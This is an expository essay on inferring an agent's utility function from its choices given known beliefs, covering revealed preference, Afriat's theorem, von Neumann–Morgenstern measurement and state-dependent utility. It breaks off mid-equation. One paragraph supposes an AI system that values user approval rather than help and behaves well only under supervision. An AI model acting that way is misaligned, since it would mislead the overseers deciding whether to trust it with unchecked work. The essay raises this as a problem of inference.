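# What choices reveal about an agent's utility function when its beliefs are known

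## What would it mean to read an agent's utility function off its choices?

An agent's choices depend on what it believes and what it wants. Researchers in several fields try to infer the wants from the choices. Economists call this revealed preference analysis. Machine-learning researchers call their version inverse reinforcement learning, and the agent they study might be a driver, a website's customer or a mouse in a maze. The usual theory represents the wants by a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and assumes that the agent picks the act with the highest average number, weighting each outcome by how likely the agent thinks it is. Choices alone rarely show whether beliefs or wants were responsible for them. If an observer already knows the beliefs exactly, the remaining questions are how much of the utility function the choices determine and whether the undetermined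 part matters.

### A person with an umbrella

Someone goes for a walk every day and decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella. They carry it if their credence in rain (the probability they assign to it) is at least 0.3, and leave it at home otherwise. An observer knows their credence each morning and sees whether they carry the umbrella.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces expected utility with much the same decision, and its terms are the standard ones. An act is something the agent can do, here taking the umbrella or leaving it. An outcome is what the agent ends up with: dry and unencumbered, dry but encumbered, or wet. The outcome depends on the act and on the weather, which the person cannot control. A utility function $U$ gives each outcome a number, and the expected utility of an act $A$ is

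$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

where $P_A(o)$ is the agent's credence that outcome $o$ will come about if it does $A$. An agent who maximises expected utility does the act with the highest total, or one of them if there is a tie.

Give "dry and unencumbered" a utility of 10 and "wet" a utility of 0. Taking the umbrella leads to "dry but encumbered" whatever the weather, so its expected utility is just the utility of that outcome. Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of $10(1-p)$, where $p$ is the credence in rain. The person switches at $p = 0.3$, where leaving the umbrella is worth 7, so "dry but encumbered" must be worth 7 as well. For any other numbers, the switch comes at

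$$p^* = \frac{U(\text{unencumbered}) - U(\text{encumbered})}{U(\text{unencumbered}) - U(\text{wet})}$$

The numerator is how bad it is for this person to carry the umbrella, and the denominator is how bad it is for them to get soaked. A threshold of 0.3 therefore means that they find carrying the umbrella three tenths as bad as getting soaked.

Weather forecasters have long used this formula in the other direction, to tell people with known costs when to act. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, shows that a user who can pay a cost C to avoid a possible loss L should do so whenever the probability of bad weather exceeds C/L. Richardson collects ratios from earlier work, including 0.125 for gritting winter roads and 0.02 to 0.05 for orchardists. An observer who saw a road authority grit its roads whenever the chance of ice exceeded 12.5 percent could infer that an untreated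 icy road costs the authority eight times as much as a night's gritting, but not the dollar amount of either.

A ratio still contains more information than a ranking, so choices under uncertainty can reveal something about the spacing between outcomes as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two people who rank the three outcomes identically and both have a credence of 0.6 in rain. The first has utilities of 10 (unencumbered), 5 (encumbered) and 0 (wet), and takes the umbrella, because taking it has a utility of 5 and leaving it has an expected utility of 4. The second has utilities of 8, 4 and 2 for the same outcomes, and leaves the umbrella, because leaving it has an expected utility of 4.4 and taking it has a utility of 4. The formula gives them thresholds of one half and two thirds, and a credence of 0.6 falls between the two.

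The agent's choices don't reveal the units of its utility function. Doubling every utility and adding 5 turns 10, 7 and 0 into 25, 19 and 5, and the threshold stays at 0.3. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number and adding a constant is called a positive affine transformation, and it never changes which act has the highest expected utility.

The umbrella habit also doesn't reveal why the person minds the rain, which most people would care about more than the units. One walker might dislike wet clothes. Another might not mind wet clothes but carry a laptop in a cloth bag. A third might mind neither, but hate the neighbours seeing them caught out unprepared. All three could have a threshold of exactly 0.3. The label "wet" covers a soaked coat, a ruined laptop and embarrassment, and a walker who leaves the umbrella at home on a rainy day gets all three together. Suppose that the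 three harms add up, and that carrying the umbrella lowers utility by 3 units. The threshold then fixes the sum of the harms at 10, but not how much each contributes. All 10 could come from the clothes, or 4 from the laptop and 6 from the other two.

### Identification

A utility function *rationalises* a set of choices if each choice maximises the function's expected value under the agent's beliefs. Every split of the 10 units above rationalises the umbrella habit. Two utility functions are *observationally equivalent* if they predict the same choices in every situation the observer sees. The *identified set* contains all the utility functions that rationalise the observed choices, given the agent's beliefs and an assumed rule for how it chooses acts based on its beliefs and utilities.

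These last two terms come from econometrics, where researchers have spent decades studying how to recover hidden quantities from data. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel 2018) surveys more than two dozen terms for identification and reduces them to one idea. An observer combines the model's assumptions with everything that unlimited data of the available kind could reveal. If only one value of the hidden quantity fits both, that quantity is *point identified*. If several values fit but others do not, it is *partially identified*, and the values that fit make up the identified set.

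How much the choices reveal depends on which quantity the observer wants to know. After enough mornings, the ratio of 0.3 is point identified. The utility function over the three outcomes is only partially identified, though little more than the choice of units remains open. A utility function that separates clothes, laptop and reputation is also partially identified, but the choices could come from anyone between a person who cares only about their laptop and one who cares only about the neighbours. "Partially identified" can therefore describe nearly complete knowledge or hardly any, so the term means little without a description of the utility functions that remain possible.

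Whether choices identify a utility function also depends on assumptions. Lewbel stresses that identification always requires a model, even in a randomised experiment. In the umbrella case, the model is that the person maximises expected utility. If they instead carry the umbrella whenever the forecast shows a cloud symbol, and the symbol appears once the chance of rain reaches 30 percent, then the threshold reflects the forecaster's choice of graphics, and we can't infer from it how bad a soaking is for them.

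### Why differences stay hidden

Two utility functions can differ without the observer noticing for three reasons, and each calls for a different response.

Some differences between utility functions cannot show up in any choice. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this *representational* unidentifiability. Their main example is units. An agent does not care whether we write its rewards in dollars or cents, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 describe the same incentives as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh recommend setting the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1 by convention, and not worrying about the difference further. The walker's utilities are 1, 0.7 and 0 on that convention.

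Amin and Singh put a second case under the same heading. An agent who is indifferent between all outcomes has a constant utility function, and whatever the agent does maximises it. The constant function therefore rationalises the umbrella habit and every other habit, so no further experiment can remove it from the identified set. The difference between a person who cares about nothing and a person who hates the rain seems to be more than notation. Amin and Singh deal with this by changing what counts as success. A method must recover the agent's preferences up to units if the agent has any, but it may return any answer if the agent is indifferent. That seems reasonable, because the constant function permits the walker's behaviour without predicting it, and an indifferent person would have no reason to switch at the same credence every morning.

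Other differences could show up in choices, but the agent never faces the options that would reveal them. Amin and Singh call this *experimental* unidentifiability. The walker's motives are an example. As long as the laptop is always in the bag and the neighbours are always at the window, observing more mornings will not separate the motives, but changing the situation would. Suppose the person leaves the laptop at home for a few weeks and now carries the umbrella only when their credence in rain is at least 0.5. The remaining harms must add up to 6, since 3/6 is 0.5, so the laptop accounted for the other 4. A few walks in a town where nobody knows the person would separate the harm to the clothes from the embarrassment in the same way.

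Whether anyone can arrange such a test is a practical matter. Lewbel points out that experimenters learn how outcomes respond only at the settings they can choose, and that nobody can run the experiment at a million degrees. But Amin and Singh show that, in their setting, an observer who can choose the agent's environments can in some cases remove experimental unidentifiability altogether.

The last reason is a shortage of data. Suppose the observer has watched only two mornings, and the person left the umbrella at a credence of 0.1 and took it at 0.6. The ratio then lies between those numbers. Observing more mornings at credences in between will resolve this *sampling* ambiguity. Econometricians distinguish it from the other two by asking what would still be unknown if the data were unlimited.

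These boundaries can shift with the circumstances. If the local forecast gave only 10 percent or 60 percent, and the person always believed it, the same gap between 0.1 and 0.6 would be experimental, and waiting would not help. If no conceivable situation could separate two outcomes, the difference between valuing one and valuing the other would be representational rather than experimental, and one could reasonably doubt whether it was a difference at all.

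### Supposing that the beliefs are known

All of this assumes that the observer knows all of the agent's credences exactly, without inferring them from the choices. Without that assumption, the utility function is harder to identify, because a person who takes an umbrella on a 30 percent forecast might hate getting wet or might think that forecasters underestimate the chance of rain. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, gives an example from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. A proposer who wants only their own payoff and a proposer who cares about both payoffs will each offer an even split if they have certain expectations about refusals.

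In practice, observers know an agent's beliefs only imperfectly. Economists commonly assume that people's credences match the true odds. Manski finds this implausible in many settings, because ordinary people trying to learn those odds face the same difficulties as economists do, and he would rather ask people for their probabilities in surveys. Exact knowledge of beliefs is an idealisation of both approaches. It is useful because any ambiguity about the utility function that remains under it cannot come from poor information about beliefs.

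### Who asks, and why

Economists want utility functions mainly to predict how people will respond to an untried policy. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark's tax on new cars, which has long been one of the highest in the world. The tax had varied so little that past data could not show directly what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences from their choices under the existing tax, then computed what the same people would do under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon emissions. Such a forecast is only as good as the inferred preferences, because nobody has yet observed choices under the new policy.

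Engineers more often want a machine to imitate a skilled person at a task whose goal nobody can write down. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. For this purpose, it hardly matters whether a driver avoids a hill to save fuel or because of an old clutch, as long as the recommended route is one the driver would choose.

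People who want to judge an agent's motives need to know its true preferences. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) distinguish understanding an agent, which requires this knowledge, from copying its behaviour, which can rely on preferences the agent does not really have as long as they help with the copying. They add that several reward functions usually fit the data, even when the data are infinite. This ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every reward function that fits would lead to the same result.

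The problem is harder when the question is about an AI system's motives. A system that values helping its users and one that values their approval will make the same choices as long as helpful acts are the ones that win approval. Somebody who only wants the help can ignore the difference, but somebody deciding whether to trust the system with work that no user will check needs to know which it values, and may have seen only choices made under supervision.

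## What do choices reveal when outcomes are certain or the odds are given?

Choices are easiest to interpret when they involve no uncertainty. A shopper who buys bread and cheese knows what they will take home, so an observer can ignore their credences and attribute the basket to their wants alone. Economists have studied this case since 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed a condition that purchases must meet if they come from consistent preferences. Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis (2022) recount in *Exact inference from finite market data* that Samuelson's condition was necessary but not sufficient, that Houthakker found a sufficient one in 1950, and that Afriat found one in 1967 that is both necessary and sufficient for any finite list of purchases.

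### What a basket reveals

Suppose a shopper always prefers more to less. If they buy basket A when they could have afforded basket B, they like A at least as much as B. If B would have left them with change, they like A strictly more, because they could have bought B and spent the change on something extra. Afriat's condition, the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), is that these comparisons never form a cycle that includes a strict preference.

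Suppose the shopper spends £10 a week. In week one a loaf costs £1 and a cheese £2, and in week two the prices are swapped. A shopper who buys 2 loaves and 4 cheeses in week one, then 4 loaves and 2 cheeses in week two, violates GARP. Each week they could have bought the other week's basket for £8, so they would have to strictly prefer each basket to the other.

Write $x^t$ for the basket bought in week $t$ and $p^t$ for the prices. Afriat's theorem, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state it, is that the purchases satisfy GARP if and only if there are numbers $u^t$ and positive numbers $\lambda^t$ such that

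$$u^s \le u^t + \lambda^t\, p^t\cdot(x^s - x^t) \quad \text{for all weeks } s \text{ and } t.$$

When such numbers exist, this utility function rationalises the purchases:

$$U(x) = \min_t \left\{ u^t + \lambda^t\, p^t\cdot(x - x^t) \right\}$$

The number $u^t$ is the utility of the basket bought in week $t$, and $\lambda^t$ is roughly what one more pound would have been worth to the shopper that week. Any basket the shopper could have afforded in week $t$ costs no more than $x^t$, so the term for that week is at most $u^t$, and the minimum can't be higher. The inequalities guarantee that $x^t$ itself reaches $u^t$, so no affordable basket has higher utility.

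The numbers are rarely unique, and different numbers can describe shoppers with different tastes. Suppose that the shopper instead buys 6 loaves and 2 cheeses in week one, when bread is cheap, and 2 loaves and 6 cheeses in week two. Each basket would have cost £14 in the other week, which is £4 over budget. With both $\lambda$s set to 1, the inequalities require only that $u^1$ and $u^2$ differ by no more than 4. Setting them to 13 and 10, and then to 10 and 13, gives two utility functions over $b$ loaves and $c$ cheeses:

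$$U = \min(b + 2c + 3,\; 2b + c) \qquad\qquad V = \min(b + 2c,\; 2b + c + 3)$$

Both functions rationalise both purchases. Under $U$, the best basket the shopper could afford was worth 13 in week one and 10 in week two, and each week they bought a basket worth that much. The same is true under $V$, where the maximums are 10 and 13. But if somebody offered the shopper one of the two baskets for free, a shopper with $U$ would take the one with more bread and a shopper with $V$ would take the one with more cheese.

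The purchases leave this open because the shopper could never afford both baskets in the same week. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) gives the general rule. All the utility functions that fit the data agree in ranking one purchased basket above another exactly when a chain of purchases connects the two. (The rule leaves out functions, such as a constant, under which a slightly different basket is sometimes no improvement.)

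### An ordering at most

The free offer would show which basket the shopper prefers, but not by how much. Under $U$ the two baskets are worth 13 and 10, and under $U^2$ they are worth 169 and 100. Squaring keeps all baskets in the same order, so a shopper with $U^2$ would buy the same things as a shopper with $U$ at any prices. The same is true of any other transformation that preserves the order. Choices among certain outcomes can therefore reveal at most how the agent ranks them, and economists call a utility function that contains only this information *ordinal*.

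Afriat's method always yields a concave utility function, under which each further loaf of bread adds no more utility than the last. This shape is no evidence that the shopper's appetite for bread diminishes, because any finite list of purchases that satisfies GARP will fit a concave function.

A few purchases may not even determine the ordering, as $U$ and $V$ show. *The Recoverability of Consumers' Preferences from Market Demand Behavior* (Mas-Colell, 1977) shows that an observer can recover the full ordering from the whole demand function, meaning what the consumer would buy at every combination of prices and income, if the preferences are well behaved. At any basket the consumer would buy, the prices give the rate at which the consumer would just be willing to swap bread for cheese. From these rates the observer can draw curves through equally good baskets, much as one could draw contour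 lines on a map from the slope of the ground at every point.

The most important proviso is a Lipschitz condition, which roughly limits how abruptly those rates can change from one basket to the next. Without it, more than one set of curves can fit the same rates. Lloyd Shapley gave an example of two consumers with different preference orderings but identical demand. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2018) point out in *Preference Identification* that direct choices between pairs of baskets would tell these consumers apart, so the ambiguity comes from the kind of data used.

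Nobody observes a whole demand function, but Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis show that a growing list of purchases can reveal much of the same information. They assume smooth preferences and prices that gradually fill out the whole range. If the consumer strictly prefers one basket to another, an observer can establish this from a finite number of purchases. No single number is enough for every pair, because after any number of purchases some baskets are still too close in value for the observer to rank. Predicting demand is easier, since within a bounded range of prices, enough purchases let the observer forecast demand everywhere in the range to any chosen accuracy, even though some pairs remain unranked.

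### When more data do not help

Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019) show in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* that orderings which fit more and more choices need not get closer to the subject's true preferences. In one example, the options are numbers between 0 and 1, and the subject prefers larger ones. The experimenter offers many pairs but never offers 0 itself. After any finite number of choices, the experimenter can fit a utility function that gives 0 a utility of 1, falls to a utility of 0 just before the smallest number offered so far, and then rises steadily back to 1. This function agrees with every choice, but it ranks the worst option level with the best. Offering smaller numbers only moves the dip closer to 0. As the data grow, the fitted orderings converge to a wrong one.

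Whatever the subject's true preferences, there are orderings that fit all the answers collected at each stage and yet converge to total indifference as the answers accumulate. An experimenter who had all the infinitely many answers at once could work out the preferences exactly by assuming that they are continuous. With only finitely many answers, that assumption is not enough, because a continuous function can still dip undetected between the options tested.

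Chambers and colleagues prove that, under two main conditions, every fitted ordering converges to the same limit, which is the subject's true preferences if the subject has preferences of the kind assumed. First, the options offered must eventually cover the space of options densely, and each must be compared with every other. Second, the experimenter must limit the preferences under consideration to a suitable class. Each member must be *locally strict*, meaning that whenever $x$ is at least as good as $y$, some option very close to $x$ is strictly preferred to some option very close to $y$. The class must also be closed, so that a sequence of its members can't converge to something outside it. In many settings it is enough to assume a weak form of transitivity and that more is better, which would have ruled out the dip.

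The result also holds when the subject makes mistakes. If the experimenter draws pairs at random and the subject picks their preferred option more than half the time, the ordering that contradicts the fewest answers still converges to their true ordering. The experimenter doesn't need to know how often the subject errs, or on which pairs.

### Measuring with odds

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to use an agent's choices between gambles to assign numerical utilities to outcomes, rather than only rank them. They took the odds as given, as with a fair die, so the agent's credences are the stated probabilities. A *lottery* is a list of outcomes with a known probability for each.

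Suppose a person might receive any sum from £0 to £100. To measure the person's utility function, we first pick two outcomes that the person does not value equally and stipulate their utilities. Here we give £0 a utility of 0 and £100 a utility of 1.

We can find the utility of £40 by offering a person a choice between £40 for certain and a lottery that pays £100 with probability $q$ and nothing otherwise. The person takes the £40 if $q$ is 0.1 and the lottery if $q$ is 0.95, and is indifferent at some value in between. Suppose this value is 0.6. The lottery then has an expected utility of $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.6$, so £40 also has a utility of 0.6. Suppose the same procedure gives £70 a utility of 0.85.

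The observer can use these numbers to predict choices they have never seen. For example, a coin toss might pay £40 on heads and £70 on tails. For this person, £40 is as good as a 60 percent chance of £100, and £70 is as good as an 85 percent chance. The coin toss is therefore as good as a 72.5 percent chance of £100, so the person should choose a 75 percent chance over it. Replacing every prize in this way reduces each lottery to a single probability of winning £100, which lets the observer rank all lotteries.

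Each step depends on an assumption about the person's preferences:

- They can compare any two lotteries (completeness), and their comparisons never go round in a circle (transitivity).
- There is a probability at which they are indifferent (continuity). Somebody who would not accept any risk of death, however small, for any sum of money has no such point.
- If they like two lotteries equally, they also like equally any two larger lotteries that differ only in which of the two they contain (independence). This permits the replacement of £40 by its equivalent inside the coin toss.

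The measurement relies mainly on independence, which makes the numbers from one choice usable in another. A person who gives extra weight to certainty violates independence. Their 0.6 would reflect partly what £40 is worth to them and partly the appeal of a sure thing, so a measurement that compared only gambles could give a different number.

Squaring the utilities used to be harmless, and now it isn't. It would give £40 a utility of 0.36, so the person should accept a 50 percent chance of £100 in place of £40. The actual person refuses anything below 60 percent. To see which changes are still harmless, let $V$ be any other function whose expected value ranks all the lotteries correctly. The person is indifferent between £40 and the 60 percent lottery, so

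$$V(40) = 0.6\,V(100) + 0.4\,V(0) = V(0) + 0.6\,[V(100) - V(0)].$$

The same equation holds for £70 with 0.85 in place of 0.6, and for every other sum with its original utility in that place. $V$ must therefore be a positive affine transformation of the original function, which is multiplied by the positive number $V(100) - V(0)$ and then has $V(0)$ added.

We can also learn something about the shape of a utility function from the measured numbers, which we couldn't from the shopping baskets. The first £40 accounts for 0.6 of the utility of £100 and the remaining £60 for 0.4, so this person's utility function can't be a straight line. People disagree about whether 0.6 is more than a summary of what the person would choose, but the number is fixed for the purpose of predicting their choices.

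### Expected utility from a few purchases

Few people will make as many choices between lotteries as this requires. Economists more often observe how someone divides a budget between payouts that depend on chance, and several have worked out what a finite set of such purchases reveals when the odds are known.

Suppose that a fair coin will be tossed. A ticket that pays £1 on heads costs 40p, and one that pays £1 on tails costs 60p. A person with £48 to spend buys 60 heads tickets and 40 tails tickets. If they maximise expected utility, the last pound spent on heads must do them as much good as the last pound spent on tails, since otherwise they would move some money across. For a smooth utility function $u$ with slope $u'$, this requires

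$$\frac{0.5\,u'(60)}{0.4} = \frac{0.5\,u'(40)}{0.6}$$

An extra pound is therefore worth one and a half times as much to this person when they have £40 as when they have £60. (This assumes that £60 is worth the same to them on heads as on tails, or in other words that their utility is not state-dependent.)

Green and Srivastava, in *Expected utility maximization and demand behavior* (1986), gave necessary and sufficient conditions for a list of purchases to fit expected utility. They are close to Afriat's inequalities, applied to each payout separately. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2014), in *Asset Demand Based Tests of Expected Utility Maximization*, simplified them for the case where the payouts are all in one good, such as money. They divide each ticket's price by the probability that it pays and call the result $\rho$, which is 0.8 for heads and 1.2 for tails in the example. Purchases fit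 an increasing, strictly concave utility function if and only if there is a positive number $\lambda_i$ for each purchase $i$ such that

$$x^i_s > x^j_{s'} \;\Rightarrow\; \lambda_i\,\rho^i_s < \lambda_j\,\rho^j_{s'}$$

where $x^i_s$ is the payout that the person bought for state $s$ in purchase $i$. The product $\lambda_i\,\rho^i_s$ is the slope of the utility function at that payout, so the condition says that the slope must fall as the payout rises.

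The test is stricter than GARP. A person who bought 40 heads tickets and 60 tails tickets would have spent £52. A single purchase can't violate GARP, so some utility function over pairs of payouts fits, but no expected utility function does, because swapping the two numbers would have given the person the same even chance of £40 or £60 for £48. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) contains a pair of purchases that also satisfy GARP but fail the test. Neither purchase was affordable when the person made the other, so some utility function fits both, but expected utility would require probabilities that contradict the known odds.

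Many utility functions can fit choices that pass the test. The purchase of 60 heads tickets and 40 tails tickets fits $u(x) = \log x$, which has slopes of 1/40 and 1/60 at the two payouts. It also fits $u(x) = 100x - x^2/2$ for sums up to £100, with slopes of 60 and 40. The two functions can imply very different choices at other payouts. Suppose the person must choose between £10 for certain and a gamble that pays £100 if they win and a penny if they lose. With the logarithm they would need at least a 75 percent chance of winning to take the gamble, and with the quadratic they would need only 19 percent. Purchases at other payouts would separate the two functions by adding information about the slope at new points. Between those points, the function can still take any shape whose slope keeps falling.

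This test assumes that the utility function is concave, which rules out anyone who likes long-shot gambles. *Revealed Preferences over Risk and Uncertainty* (Polisson, Quah and Renou, 2020) gives a method that can work without this assumption. The method reduces the infinitely many alternatives in each budget to a finite grid built from the payouts the person chose, so a computer can check whether any increasing utility function fits. Dropping concavity can only enlarge the identified set. Any data that passed the test before will still pass, and functions that bend upwards over some range may now fit too.

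Purchases at a single set of odds have another weakness. Kubler and colleagues construct an agent who does not maximise expected utility, because the agent's attitude to money changes with the odds. When three states have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the agent behaves exactly like an expected utility maximiser with

$$u(x) = -\left(e^{-0.6x} + e^{-0.3x} + e^{-0.1x}\right).$$

If the probabilities change to 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15, the exponents change to those values too, and the new function is not a positive affine transformation of the old one. An observer who had seen only the original odds would not detect a problem, however much they varied the prices. The utility function they recovered would give wrong predictions as soon as the odds changed.

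### With every lottery on offer

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's procedure avoids this problem by varying the odds, though it need not vary them much. Chambers and colleagues point out in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* that lotteries from one small region are enough, provided the probabilities can move in every direction within it. Suppose the person above faces only lotteries over £0, £40 and £100 in which each sum has a probability close to one third. They will be indifferent to moving one percentage point of probability away from £40 if 0.6 of a point goes to £100 and 0.4 to £0. Independence implies that they would be indifferent to the same exchange at any other odds, so the observer again finds that £40 has a utility of 0.6.

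The zero and the unit remain arbitrary, but the observer still has to fix them. The utilities 0, 0.6 and 1 describe the same person as 1, 1.06 and 1.1, or as 1, 1.006 and 1.01. Continuing this sequence preserves the preferences at every step, but the utilities converge to 1, 1 and 1, which describe somebody who doesn't care what they get. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering utility*, use a sequence like this to show that an observer can learn an agent's preferences perfectly while the estimated utilities converge to the wrong values. Fixing the utility of the lowest sum at 0 and the highest at 1 prevents this. They prove that under this convention, for agents who prefer more money to less, utilities converge whenever the preferences do.

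"Every lottery" has to include lotteries over outcomes that normally occur together, such as the umbrella walker's soaked coat, ruined laptop and embarrassment. An experimenter who could offer any combination of the three, at any odds, could measure how much the walker minds each one and whether the combined harm equals the sum of the separate harms. Doing this for every outcome would determine the utility function except for the choice of zero and unit.

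## What does knowing the agent's credences settle?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method needs lotteries with stated odds, but most real gambles don't have them. Someone choosing health insurance isn't told their chance of injury, so they rely on their credences.

Someone who buys expensive injury insurance might think injury likely or might dread it greatly. Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, explains why the difference matters for changing people's behaviour. If people leave their seat belts off because the belts are uncomfortable, a government should get the belts redesigned. If they believe that only reckless drivers crash, it should run an information campaign. Grant and Karni (2002), in *Why Does it Matter that Beliefs and Valuations be Correctly Represented?*, show that an employer who misjudges how much of an employee's behaviour is due to beliefs and how much to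 utilities can write an incentive contract that leads the employee to act against the employer's interests.

### Credence times utility

Suppose that the world could turn out in several ways, called states, and that an act gives the agent a prize in each of them. The same prize might be worth more in one state than in another, in which case the agent's utility is *state-dependent*. Write $p(s)$ for the agent's credence in state $s$ and $u(s,x)$ for the utility of prize $x$ in that state. An act $f$ that gives prize $f(s)$ in state $s$ has an expected utility of

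$$EU(f) = \sum_s p(s)\,u(s, f(s)).$$

The credence and the utility appear only as a product. Take any other credences $q$ that give zero to exactly the same states as $p$, and rescale the utilities to compensate:

$$u'(s,x) = \frac{p(s)\,u(s,x)}{q(s)}$$

If $q(s)\,u'(s,x)$ equals $p(s)\,u(s,x)$ for every state and prize, every act has the same expected utility under both pairs, so no choice among acts can distinguish an agent with credence $p$ and utility function $u$ from one with $q$ and $u'$. For example, a person with a credence of 0.5 in injury would buy the same insurance policies as a second person with a credence of 0.1 who cares five times as much about money when injured, and five ninths as much when healthy, as the first person does.

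In 1954 Leonard Savage listed axioms for choices under uncertainty and proved that an agent who satisfies them acts as if maximising expected utility with a unique set of credences. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, explains that the credences are unique only if we also assume that each prize has the same utility in every state. The axioms don't guarantee this. They require the agent's preferences among prizes to be the same in every state, but multiplying all the utilities in one state by five doesn't change those preferences. One could even attribute the same credences to everyone who satisfies Savage's axioms and explain all the differences in their behaviour by their utilities.

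### Dollars and yen

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane published an example in 1990 in which both ways of fixing the utilities look natural. Tomorrow a dollar will be worth 100, 125 or 150 yen. An agent is indifferent between three tickets, one for each exchange rate, that pay one dollar at that rate and nothing otherwise. The sums are small enough that we can assume twice as much money is twice as good.

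An observer who thinks in dollars assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the agent at every exchange rate, and infers a credence of 1/3 in each rate. For a second observer, who thinks in yen, the tickets pay 100, 125 and 150 yen. If a yen is worth the same to the agent at every rate, the agent's indifference between the tickets implies that $100\,p_1 = 125\,p_2 = 150\,p_3$, so the agent must think the smallest payment the most likely.

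| Yen to the dollar | Credence if a dollar has constant value | Credence if a yen has constant value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3333 | 0.4054 |
| 125 | 0.3333 | 0.3243 |
| 150 | 0.3333 | 0.2703 |

The two observers agree about every choice the agent makes, whether the prizes are in dollars, yen or both. But the credences they attribute to the agent depend on a conventional choice of currency. Baccelli (2019) makes this point about a simpler version of the case in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*.

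Knowing the credences settles which currency, if either, has constant value to the agent. If they are 1/3 each, a dollar is worth the same at every rate, and a yen is worth 1.5 times as much at 100 to the dollar as at 150. If they are the numbers in the last column, a yen has constant value and the dollar varies. If they are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, neither currency has constant value, perhaps because the agent does most of their shopping in a third country. The agent's indifference would then imply that a dollar is worth 2.5 times as much at the last rate as at the first, and a yen about 1.67 times as much.

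### Mr Smith's bets

Robert Aumann described a more problematic case in a letter to Savage, and *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) works through several versions of it. Mr Smith's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Mr Smith is a surgeon, and someone tries to learn his expert opinion by offering him bets on the result.

In one version, Mr Smith's credence in her survival is 0.5, and he would enjoy everything half as much without her. A sum of $x$ pounds has a utility of $x$ if she lives and $x/2$ if she dies. Multiplied by his credences, these utilities become $0.5x$ and $0.25x$, so he bets like a man who values money equally in both cases and has a credence of 2/3 in her survival. An observer who knows that his credence is 0.5 can correctly take the same bets as evidence that money would be worth half as much to him if she died.

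In another version, nothing would matter to him after her death. He would then give up nothing for a bet that pays money only if she dies, exactly as if he were certain that she would survive. Bets alone can't distinguish a credence of zero from a utility that is the same for every prize, but knowing his credence can. If his credence in her death is 0.5, his lack of interest in the bet shows that he wouldn't care about money if she died. If his credence is zero, his bets can't show what he would want if she died, because zero multiplied by any utility is zero.

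Baccelli's later paper points out that knowing the agent's credences adds only the comparison of utilities between states. Rescaling the utilities in a state changes neither the ranking of prizes within that state nor the relative sizes of the gaps between them. An observer can therefore learn how the value of extra money to Mr Smith diminishes if his wife lives, or if she dies, without knowing his credences (provided that neither is zero). Many decision theorists want only this within-state information from a utility function.

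### What remains unknown

Suppose the observer knows $p$ exactly and can offer the agent any act, including acts whose prize in a given state is a lottery with known odds. Suppose also that two utility functions, $u$ and $u'$, both rationalise all of the agent's choices.

Consider first the acts that differ only in state $s$. Choices among them are choices between lotteries, so by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem $u'$ must equal $u$ within that state except for a scale and a constant:

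$$u'(s,x) = c(s)\,u(s,x) + d(s), \qquad c(s) > 0.$$

Now consider trade-offs between two states. Lotteries let the observer make an improvement as small as they like, so they can find an improvement in state $s$ that the agent values exactly as much as some improvement in state $t$. Write $\Delta_s$ and $\Delta_t$ for the two gains in utility according to $u$. Under the two functions, the agent's indifference means that

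$$p(s)\,\Delta_s = p(t)\,\Delta_t \quad\text{and}\quad p(s)\,c(s)\,\Delta_s = p(t)\,c(t)\,\Delta_t.$$

Dividing one equation by the other gives $c(s) = c(t)$, so all the states share a single scale $c$. The constants $d(s)$ can take any values, because they add the same amount, $\sum_s p(s)\,d(s)$, to the expected utility of every act and so don't affect how the acts compare.

The identified set therefore contains every function that has the form $c\,u(s,x) + d(s)$ in states with positive credence and takes any values in states with zero credence. If all prizes are equally good in some state, the argument about scales does not apply there, but the formula still holds. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, give the equivalent result for the products of credence and utility. The result does not require lotteries. Wakker (1987), in *Subjective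 Probabilities for State Dependent Continuous Utility*, gets the same form when the prizes are sums of money, provided that the agent's preferences are continuous and depend on at least three states.

If there are ten states, all with positive credence, knowing the credences fixes the nine relative scales. The ten constants and the common scale are still free, which makes eleven free numbers. The previous kind of measurement, in which the agent could choose among lotteries over every outcome, left only two.

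### Wishes about things the agent can't affect

The constants can determine which outcome the agent prefers. Let Mr Smith's utility be $x + K$ if his wife lives and $x/2$ if she dies, with $x$ now in thousands of pounds. He desperately wants her to live if $K$ is 1,000, and wants her dead if $K$ is −1,000. With the same credences, he would accept the same bets in either case, because $K$ adds $0.5K$ to the value of every bet. An observer who knew his credences and offered him every possible bet on the operation therefore still couldn't tell which result he wanted.

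He would reveal this if he could influence the result. Suppose that he has £100,000 and can pay for a better surgeon, who would raise his credence in her survival from 0.5 to 0.6. If the most he would pay is $c$ thousand pounds, he is indifferent at that price, so

$$0.5(100 + K) + 0.5 \cdot \frac{100}{2} = 0.6(100 - c + K) + 0.4 \cdot \frac{100 - c}{2}$$

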